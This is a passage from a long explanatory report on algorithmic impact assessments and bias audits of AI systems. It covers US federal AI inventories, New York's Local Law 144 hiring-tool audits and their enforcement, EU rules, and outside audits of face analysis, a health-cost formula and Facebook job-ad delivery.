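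When agencies did have to give a reason, they often reused one. The Justice Department explained all 32 of its "presumed" entries with the same sentence, which restated the definition of high-impact AI and asserted that the use did not meet it. One of those entries was for LexisNexis Accurint, which the department had counted in 2024 as affecting people's rights. It described the tool's outputs identically in both years. In 2024 it left the question about an impact assessment blank, and after it reclassified the tool, the question no longer applied.

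Some changes look like corrections. The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft office assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and it is hard to see why they ever had it. The changes at Homeland Security are more troubling. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travellers in July 2026 without giving a reason, and deleted the answers about safeguards it had already published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its licence plate reader back to the pilot stage and deleted the answers for that tool too.

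Whether a system is classed as high-impact depends largely on whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's policies, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that this can be very hard to tell. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. The test also produces inconsistent results. The 2025 inventory has two entries for PATTERN, a score that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, and the Bureau of Prisons did not.

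Hiring tools may largely escape the rules this way. The government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI used to help evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). A federal agency could then score Joan's application with the logistics company's tool and never assess the tool's impact, as long as a recruiter made the final choice. People also made the final choice in the Washington experiment, and most followed the biased recommendations.

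An agency can't classify a system it has not listed. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in 2023 that 15 of the 20 federal inventories it examined were incomplete or inaccurate. The New York State Comptroller reported in an August 2026 follow-up audit that New York City still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for handling the public's concerns about them. A resident who suspects that a city agency has scored her unfairly may be unable to look up the tool or find out where to complain.

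### Europe's version

The EU's AI Act requires only some deployers to carry out an impact assessment. Under Article 27, as adopted in 2024, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. Companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do one too. The deployer must describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what will happen if the harm occurs, and then notify the national authority. An ordinary private employer such as the logistics company is not covered, even though hiring tools count as high-risk under the Act. The EU changed the Act's timetable in 2026, so older guides list outdated start dates.

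The Netherlands tested a similar assessment in advance. In its report on the pilots, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended closer coordination between public bodies, especially where several municipalities use the same algorithm. It also called for clarity on how the assessment relates to other risk, impact and compliance assessments the same officials may have to complete. If ten towns buy the same model, assessing its design ten times would be wasteful, but each town would still have to assess its own use, because the model may work well for one town's population and badly for another's.

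### Form-filling, or a record for others

Critics argue that officials who assess their own projects will treat the assessment as a form to complete. The American inventories contain plenty of evidence for this. In many entries, the Justice Department answered every question about safeguards by stating that the official in charge had relied on the department's AI governance practices. In its entry for a résumé screening tool already in use, Homeland Security wrote that a future impact assessment would identify the potential impacts.

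Canada's published answers are longer but can be just as empty. One assessment covers a machine-learning model that sorts a backlog of recalculations for unemployment benefits. Officials had to explain how they would confine the system to its intended needs, and their answer begins by stressing strict adherence to the government's guidelines on automated decisions, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. This may be partly because officials don't know what a good answer looks like. Someone who had worked on Canada's directive told parliamentarians that departments kept asking what standard they had to meet, and that nobody had developed one, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

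Late assessments are especially likely to be a formality. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of older kinds of assessment, found several studies in which officials carried out assessments after the key decisions. Some decision-makers never received the results of health assessments because the work was not finished in time. Canada addresses this by requiring departments to start assessments in the design phase, but outsiders see only the version from just before launch.

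Supporters reply that even a poor assessment leaves a record that others can use. Drawing on a trial in Britain's National Health Service, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* argues that assessments help entrench accountability. There is good evidence that outsiders use the records. Researchers could question the rating of Canada's visa system only because the department had published its reasoning. According to the OECD, the Canadian government also used the assessments, among other sources, to compile its AI register.

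The reply is weaker where records are sparse or don't last. American agencies publish short answers about their assessments but don't have to publish the assessments themselves. FedScoop reported that the Labor Department keeps its forms in a "secure repository". New inventories also replace old ones, and Das and colleagues compare the result to a palimpsest, a manuscript scraped and written over. Veterans Affairs stated in 2024 that its Care Assessment Needs Score used race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left that answer blank, though nothing in the inventory indicates that the score itself had changed.

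ICE rewrote its account of the "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. In 2024 the agency listed false positives and bias as risks and described a process for contesting the result. A year later it mentioned only false positives, no longer listed country of origin among the features, and stated that the law did not allow appeals. A reader who saw only the newer entry would not know that the agency had described the system differently. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers for each system, a public log of changes, and a stated reason whenever an agency reclassifies a use. These measures would take little work compared with the assessments, and would make it much harder for an agency to delete an awkward answer unnoticed.

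### Whether assessments reduce unfairness

All of this evidence is about whether officials did the assessments and how well they filled them in. None of the studies measured selection or error rates before and after an assessment, or compared assessed systems with similar ones that did not require one. Officials may accurately complete the form for an unfair system, or test a system carefully but leave the form blank.

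Agencies withdrew some systems around the time the American rules took hold, which is the nearest thing to evidence that the rules had an effect. By July 2026 ICE had retired the Hurricane Score and a résumé screening tool first used in January, and the State Department had retired a high-impact pilot. The deadline may well have prompted some of these decisions, but an agency might drop a marginal tool just to avoid the paperwork, whether or not the tool was unfair. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, guessed that ICE dropped the Hurricane Score because it did not help as intended, in which case the decision would have had little to do with fairness.

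In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) consider how the deployer responds to the findings to be the most important question about assessments. They raise it in an account of a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California. The pilot became front-page news while the assessment was under way. When an organisation changes course after such publicity, it is hard to separate the effect of the assessment from that of the news coverage.

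Researchers could use Canada's scoring to measure the effect more directly. A system that scores 49% is probably much like one that scores 52%, but the second falls into Level III and faces stricter duties. If departments published error rates for each group of applicants, researchers could compare systems just below the Level III threshold with systems just above it. They would need far more than 22 assessments. They would also have to check for an unusual number of scores just below the threshold, because officials know the scoring rules and can adjust their answers to stay under it.

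## Audits required by law

Officials who assess their own systems can leave awkward questions blank, so some legislators have required audits by outsiders instead. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require them for commercial hiring tools. The city enacted it in late 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays.

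### What New York requires

The duty falls on the employer or employment agency. Before an employer uses an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion at a New York office, an independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a developer may commission the audit and share it with customers, but the employer remains responsible. The auditor must not work for or have a financial interest in either company, or have helped to build or use the tool. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. The client still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

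The auditor calculates a rate for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic groups, and each combination of the two. If the tool picks or rejects people, this is the selection rate. If it gives scores, this is the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

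The employer must publish these figures, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date it started using the tool. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice, although a general notice on its careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for an accommodation that other laws require, such as one for a disability. Applicants who are not entitled to an accommodation have no right to have a person assess them instead.

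The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 for women and keep using the tool. DCWP can penalise employers only for skipping the audit, the publication or the notice. Laws against discrimination still apply, and the city's Commission on Human Rights enforces the local one.

The fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but notes that the law doesn't define whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. A fine of that size would deter an employer facing the invented $40,000 cost of compliance used earlier, provided the city caught at least one breach in thirteen.

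### Why a missing audit proves little

Five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, so these figures look like evidence that many employers were disobeying the law.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies use the same screening tool. The first gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, and work history and an interview 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each, so it doesn't. Applicants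 cannot see these weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer's view of them. The weights may also understate the tool's real influence, as the Washington experiment suggests.

Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. They give seven possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside it, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have had an audit and kept the results private to limit its legal risk. It may have sent notices by email or post, or put the documents where the students couldn't find them. Some of these are breaches and some are legal. The students found audits from 18 of the 391 employers, so the share of covered employers that had published one could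 be as low as 5%, if all 391 used covered tools, or as high as 100%, if only those 18 did.

Keeping a bad result private can also be cheaper than publishing it, since a discrimination case could cost far more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues therefore warn that the published audits may not be representative.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, the largest study of the audits themselves, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and some employers overwrote old reports by posting new ones at the same web address. The team found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and, where the report named it, one type of job. Two of the six researchers work for the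 American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of the 386 ratios in an earlier batch of reports were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of individual ratios. An audit that covers every group and combination contains 23 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 17 of them would have a 50% chance of containing at least one low ratio. This calculation is a simplification, because the ratios are not independent and the highest group in each comparison automatically gets 1.0. But it shows why one low ratio is weak evidence against a tool, particularly when the group is small.

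All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. In the remaining sets, the disadvantaged group varied with no clear pattern.

Over half the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as the law defines the ratio. The auditors had chosen a different group for comparison, sometimes because the highest group was very small. This can raise the ratios a good deal. If a small group has a selection rate of 60%, the next group 50% and a third group 45%, the third group's ratio is 0.75 under the law's definition and 0.90 if the auditor skips the small group.

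In some audits, the data were a bigger problem than the calculations. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used test data. The city allows test data when there are too few real records, but DCWP has set no standards for it. One auditor made up applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate, so neither audit could show how the tool treats people.

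Developers nonetheless used the audits in their marketing. One wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient to keep its clients, or clients with failing tools may never have published their audits.

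### What missing data can hide

Applicants don't have to state their sex or race, and many choose not to. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed. Auditors must leave these people out of the ratios, and DCWP forbids them to guess the missing details from names or other clues.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the missing people could change each result. Suppose that a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and that *x* applicants are of unknown group. If all *x* belong to this group, its true selection rate must lie between two limits:

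*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

In a hypothetical audit, 1,000 applicants stated their race and 100 did not. The tool selected 90 of the 200 applicants known to belong to group B, or 45%. The highest group's selection rate is 50%, so the published impact ratio is 0.90. If all 100 applicants who did not state their race belong to group B, its selection rate lies between 90/300 = 30%, if the tool rejected all of them, and 190/300 = 63%, if it selected all of them. Dividing by 50% gives an impact ratio anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27.

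On this assumption, 70% of the published impact ratios could be below 0.8. But the assumption is extreme, because it puts every missing person in whichever group is being examined. Gerchick and colleagues also tried assuming that the missing people are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants. Group B makes up a fifth of the known applicants in the example, so it would get 20 of the 100 missing people. Its selection rate would then be between 90/220 = 41% and 110/220 = 50%, and its impact ratio between 0.82 and 1.00. On the second assumption, 28% of the published ratios could be below 0.8.

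The second assumption is probably too mild, because people who expect discrimination may be more likely to withhold their race. But both percentages describe the worst case, in which the tool rejected every person with missing data who was assigned to the group, and both include ratios that were already below 0.8. They measure how many results the audits left unresolved, and are not estimates of how many tools are unfair.

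Auditors could narrow the range with little extra work by publishing how many of the missing people the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If it selected 45 of the 100 in the example, the worst case for group B is that all 55 of those rejected belong to it and none of those selected do, which gives a selection rate of 90/255 = 35%. In the best case, only the 45 selected belong to group B, and its rate is 135/245 = 55%. The impact ratio must then lie between 0.71 and 1.10, a much narrower range than before, without anyone disclosing their race.

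### Averages across jobs and employers

An employer can rely on an audit that pools records from many users of the same tool, as long as the employer contributed some of its own records or is using the tool for the first time. The pooled records can come from employers hiring for different kinds of jobs. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the developer HireVue, and they think the reports probably share the same underlying analyses. A reader of one of these reports can't tell how much of it describes the employer that posted it.

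Pooling is reasonable for small employers, which would need years to collect enough applicants for an audit of their own. But an average can hide a problem in one job. Stanford researchers reported in June 2026 that hiring tools can pass audits and still disadvantage groups in particular roles. Invented figures for a logistics company show how this can happen:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
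|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse pickers | 400 of 800 = 50% | 400 of 800 = 50% | 1.00 |
| Shift planners | 100 of 200 = 50% | 50 of 200 = 25% | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 450 of 1,000 = 45% | 0.90 |

The pooled ratio of 0.90 looks fine, but women who apply to be planners, as Joan did, are half as likely as men to be selected. Pooling can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose a tool selects 60% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, regardless of sex. If 800 men apply for the first job and 200 for the second, while 200 women apply for the first and 800 for the second, the overall selection rates are 52% for men and 28% for women, a ratio of 0.54. Publishing the results for each job would prevent both mistakes, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits.

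The scoring rate has a similar weakness, because few employers interview everyone who scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 55% of the men and 45% of the women score above the median. The published ratio is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, and men's and women's scores follow bell curves with the same spread, about 122 men and 78 women get interviews, a ratio of 0.64. An auditor could report ratios at several cut-off scores, including the one the employer uses, but the law requires only the ratio at the median.

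### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement, report 2024-N-6, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement system ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the published bias audits of 32 companies, where DCWP had found one problem.

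These figures cover only the most visible employers. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP took the 32 names from lists of companies with published audits, which Cornell University researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The potential problems concerned the audits' quality and data, the auditors' independence, and how employers had posted the results. One company could have had several, so the count doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law. It also doesn't measure how many employers should have published an audit but did not. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

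The department relied mainly on complaints, and received only two about hiring tools in the whole period, according to Hoodline (2026). The city's telephone hotline was part of the reason. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. But even if the hotline had lost three in four genuine complaints, the two received would suggest only about eight attempts in a city with millions of workers, so misrouting can't be the whole explanation. The larger obstacle is probably that applicants who get no notice have no reason to suspect a tool was used, which makes the employers that comply least with the law the least likely to attract complaints.

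Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that her department, DCWP, was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described an "education-first approach" and noted that complaints had been few. The city's technology office had agreed to help, but the Comptroller found that DCWP had not consulted it when judging possible violations.

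Sources also disagree about whether the department could investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to do so, while the Comptroller concluded that it could but rarely did. The Comptroller's view fits better with the department's general powers because, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), its commissioner can issue subpoenas.

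### What the city has changed

DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more use of the technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller had found. The accepted changes should improve how the department handles complaints, but the refusals leave it with little chance of finding an employer that has published nothing.

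Official sources contain little about what has happened since. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, explained how to complain online about a missing audit, summary or notice. The only outreach it listed was three meetings in May 2023, and it still stated that enforcement "will begin" that July. It did not mention the Comptroller's report or any change in procedure.

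The department has become larger and more aggressive under a new commissioner, Samuel Levine. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), he told the City Council in May that the department had an authorised staff of 561, the most in its history, but had filled only 409 of those posts. He listed settlements under laws on delivery workers' pay, work schedules and fees charged to restaurants, but did not mention Local Law 144. In the autumn he set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale expects the department's new research division to support more complex investigations, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

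New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, which became Local Law 25 of 2026, requires a study of how automated tools affect employees. Council members have also proposed an office with an online portal for complaints about AI. The portal would make complaining easier, but applicants would still have to know that a tool had scored them.

### States that chose notice instead

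Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires employers to give notice of a tool rather than audit it (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). The notice must name the tool and describe its purpose, the personal data it analyses and the sources of those data. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which would have been more useful to Joan than the tool's name.

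Connecticut still gives employers a reason to test their tools for bias. If an applicant sues for discrimination, the court may consider that testing, and careful testing might help the employer. In New York, an honest audit with a bad result mostly brings the employer legal risk. But the public doesn't get to read the results of testing under the Connecticut rule, and an employer that doesn't expect a lawsuit can skip it.

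Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for race or other protected characteristics. Employers must also tell workers about the AI, but in June the state postponed the detailed rules on how to do so. The law does not require anyone to measure the AI's results. New York's law does, but it sets no limit on them.

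### Europe's audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they meet their duties under the Act. These audits cover matters such as illegal content, advertising and risks to the public, so they only indirectly concern decisions about individuals. But they show how an audit required by law works when the auditor has wide access and a regulator can punish companies for faults.

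The platform chooses its auditor, subject to stricter conditions than New York's. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any in the following 12. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The platform has to give it access to data and premises and answer its questions. These conditions remove some conflicts of interest, but an auditor that wants to keep a valuable client for ten years still has a reason to be lenient.

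Auditors judge compliance with each legal duty separately and then give an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative finding makes the overall opinion negative. Large accounting firms carried out most of the first audits, which the platforms published in late 2024, and several of the overall opinions were negative. So auditors do sometimes publicly criticise the platforms that choose and pay them. This may be easier when the law requires publication and the regulator knows exactly which companies owe a report. The European Commission designates the platforms that the law covers, so a platform can't quietly decide that the law doesn't apply to it, as a New York employer can.

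A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to state how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. It is less clear that the audits lead to such fines. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million over its paid blue ticks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data. The Commission opened the case in December 2023, nearly a year before the first audits came out, so the audits can't have prompted the case.

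The European audits are also harder to check than New York's. A second auditor can recalculate an impact ratio in minutes, but has no formula for deciding whether a platform has done enough to reduce a risk to public debate.

### California's auditor laws

In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills about those who audit AI. AB 1405 provides for a public registry of AI auditors by 2029, and SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that check AI systems.

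The case for a registry is strong where anyone can claim to be an auditor, as in New York. Customers and regulators could see who is in the business and check for complaints about an auditor's work for earlier clients. Specialist verification bodies might also develop the technical knowledge that DCWP lacked, and update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law.

The main objection is that registration doesn't prove an auditor is competent. If it requires only a form and a fee, it could make weak auditors look officially approved. Verification bodies that compete for developers' business also face the pressure to be lenient that Cen and Alur describe in auditing generally. A careless check matters more if a certificate protects the developer in court, as an early version of SB 813 proposed, because an injured person could then go uncompensated. Random rechecks of the kind used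 in Gujarat would reduce this risk, but they need funding.

Another weakness is that 2029 is more than two years away, while AI models change within months. A registry and a supply of good auditors also don't help an applicant if the employer has no duty to hire an auditor.

### What a better law could fix

Most of the faults in New York came from choices in the law and its rules, and many would be easy to correct. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the city before they use a tool, and that the city publish all the audits in one place and keep the old ones. Each audit would identify the version of the tool and use a standard format. A legislature could also base the duty on whether a tool scores applicants at all, rather than on how much weight an employer says it gives the score. That would largely end null compliance, although employers could still hide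 a tool. Experience in Europe suggests that a clear list of who must report makes a large difference.

A legislature could also add age, disability and pregnancy, which New York's audits don't cover. However, each new group adds ratios based on fewer people. Suppose a group makes up 2% of 5,000 applicants, the smallest share an audit must include, and a fair tool gives everyone a 50% chance of selection. With only 100 people in the group, chance alone could put its selection rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%, and its impact ratio from 0.8 to 1.2. Better drafting can't remove that uncertainty. Pooling data from more employers reduces it, but brings back the problem of averages.

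Auditing itself has other limits. Impact ratios compare the groups the auditor chose, so they would reveal Joan's penalty only if it lowered women's results enough to show up in the totals. They also don't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. The audit covers last year's applicants, and it doesn't lead to any of them being reconsidered.

No one yet knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues argue that researchers can't find out while employers decide for themselves whether they must report. To measure the law's effect, the city would need selection rates from before and after it took effect, both from employers that published audits and from those that did not. DCWP could start by using its subpoena power to ask a random sample of employers which tools they use.

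## Outside audits and what changed after them

No client can stop an outside auditor from publishing a bad result, but the developer usually has no duty to respond. Still, large, measured improvements have followed some outside audits.

### Face-analysis products before and after publicity

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Like any software developer, they could submit photographs and see the answers, but not the models or the training data. Most existing collections of test photographs contained few women or people with darker skin, so the researchers built their own from pictures of about 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. To measure unfairness, they calculated each product's error rate for each combination of sex and skin type.

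They sent the results to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the maker of Face++, in December 2017, and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered:

| Product | In the first audit? | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
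|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% |

The improvements are too large to be due to chance. The collection included about 270 darker-skinned women, so chance would typically shift their error rates by less than three percentage points, and the smallest fall in those rates was almost 18 points. Each product became fairer and also more accurate overall. Errors for lighter-skinned men barely changed, because there were hardly any to begin with.

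The comparison suggests that publicity prompted the changes. In 2018, Amazon's and Kairos's products still made about as many mistakes on darker-skinned women as the three named products had made before the audit. IBM and Microsoft also referred to the audit when they announced their new versions.

But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their products could have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The researchers also chose Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, and Amazon because it was promoting its product to police forces. IBM released its new version only 66 days after receiving the results, so it may have started work on it before then. And five companies are too few to rule out other differences between those that were named and those that were not.

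Companies can also prepare for a test they know about. Buolamwini and Gebru had not released their photographs, but they had published enough detail for others to rebuild the collection. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, so a customer who acted on every answer would have had the higher error rate.

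The improvement was also limited to one task, guessing a person's sex. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of them on whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. A product that has become better at guessing sex may still make false matches, which can lead police to the wrong person.

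IBM left the facial recognition market in June 2020, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to police, at least temporarily. These decisions may have protected more people than the new versions did. But they came during nationwide protests against police racism, two years after the first audit, so it is hard to know how much the audits contributed.

### A health formula that predicted cost

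The formula that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care had a fault that a test from outside would probably have missed. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, could explain it because a large academic hospital gave them the formula's scores, the insurance data that went into it, the outcome it was designed to predict, and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They had no contact with the developer, Optum, until they had finished, and no agreement limited what they could publish.

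The formula used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the extra-care programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, averaging $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score.

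Spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles to care such as transport and work, how doctors treat Black patients, and how much those patients trust their doctors. Lower spending led to lower scores, so at the cut-off for automatic selection Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

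The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5% in a simulation that used no new formula, though Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute the rise to a closer measure of need. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which would not be available to any formula in advance.

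The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. These results are a better guide to what a developer could achieve. They describe the top 3% of patients under each model, in a sample that was 11.9% Black:

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
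| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black and found more of the illness, but it was worse at finding expensive patients. A health system that runs the programme to save money might therefore prefer to predict cost. The table shows how much the results depend on this choice, but it doesn't show which aim is right.

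Doctors had patients' records and were free to use their own judgement, but they did little to correct the formula's bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the most predicted illness.

When the researchers contacted Optum, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients in that group had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. Optum and the researchers then tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers worked on this without pay and hoped Optum would build the change into a later version.

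Optum was less accommodating in public, calling the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many data besides cost to select patients, as Susan Morse of Healthcare Finance News reported. This objection has some merit, since doctors had the final say on most patients, but the enrolment figures suggest that the other data made little difference at this hospital. New York regulators told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, to stop using the formula or show that there was no problem, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

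It is not clear what happened to the product. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study, told a US Senate committee in February 2024 that he didn't know if the formula was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*. If he didn't know, patients are unlikely to be able to find out. The 84% reduction is therefore a test result and doesn't show what happened to patients.

The study had a clearer effect on other organisations. In November 2019 the University of Chicago's business school set up an initiative that helps health systems list the algorithms they use and check them for bias. The study was so well known that the initiative hardly had to advertise, according to Chicago Booth's *Holding algorithmic bias at bay*. Organisations that worked with it included Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Carolina, according to Becker's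 Hospital Review's *UChicago releases playbook to eliminate AI bias in healthcare*. Neither account gives figures on whether the organisations' selection of patients became fairer.

### Job advertisements on Facebook

Optum confirmed the fault in its formula within months, whereas Facebook's owner, Meta, has disputed complaints about its advertising for years. On Facebook, an advertiser chooses a target audience, and the company's software then selects who in that audience sees the ad, largely by predicting who will respond. Both steps can exclude people. In 2016, ProPublica journalists bought a housing ad and managed to exclude Black users from its audience. Under a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode.

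The settlement did not change how the software selected which people in a target audience saw an ad. In 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues showed how much this selection mattered by buying ads and giving them all the same target audience. Their ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and their ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female.

The campaign group Global Witness ran a similar test in Britain in 2021. It placed ads that linked to real vacancies and asked Facebook to show them to adults in the country, without specifying men or women. Facebook's own dashboard gave the sex of the people who saw each one:

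| Job advertised | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 96% | 4% |
| Pilot | 75% | 25% |
| Psychologist | 23% | 77% |
| Nursery nurse | 5% | 95% |

Anyone with a small advertising budget could repeat this test, but it doesn't show why the audiences were so lopsided. The software learns from clicks, so if more men than women click on ads for mechanics, it will show the ads to more men. A woman who wants to be a mechanic can't click on an ad she never sees, so the resulting audience is an incomplete reflection of users' interests. This is Joan's problem at an earlier stage, since Joan could at least apply.

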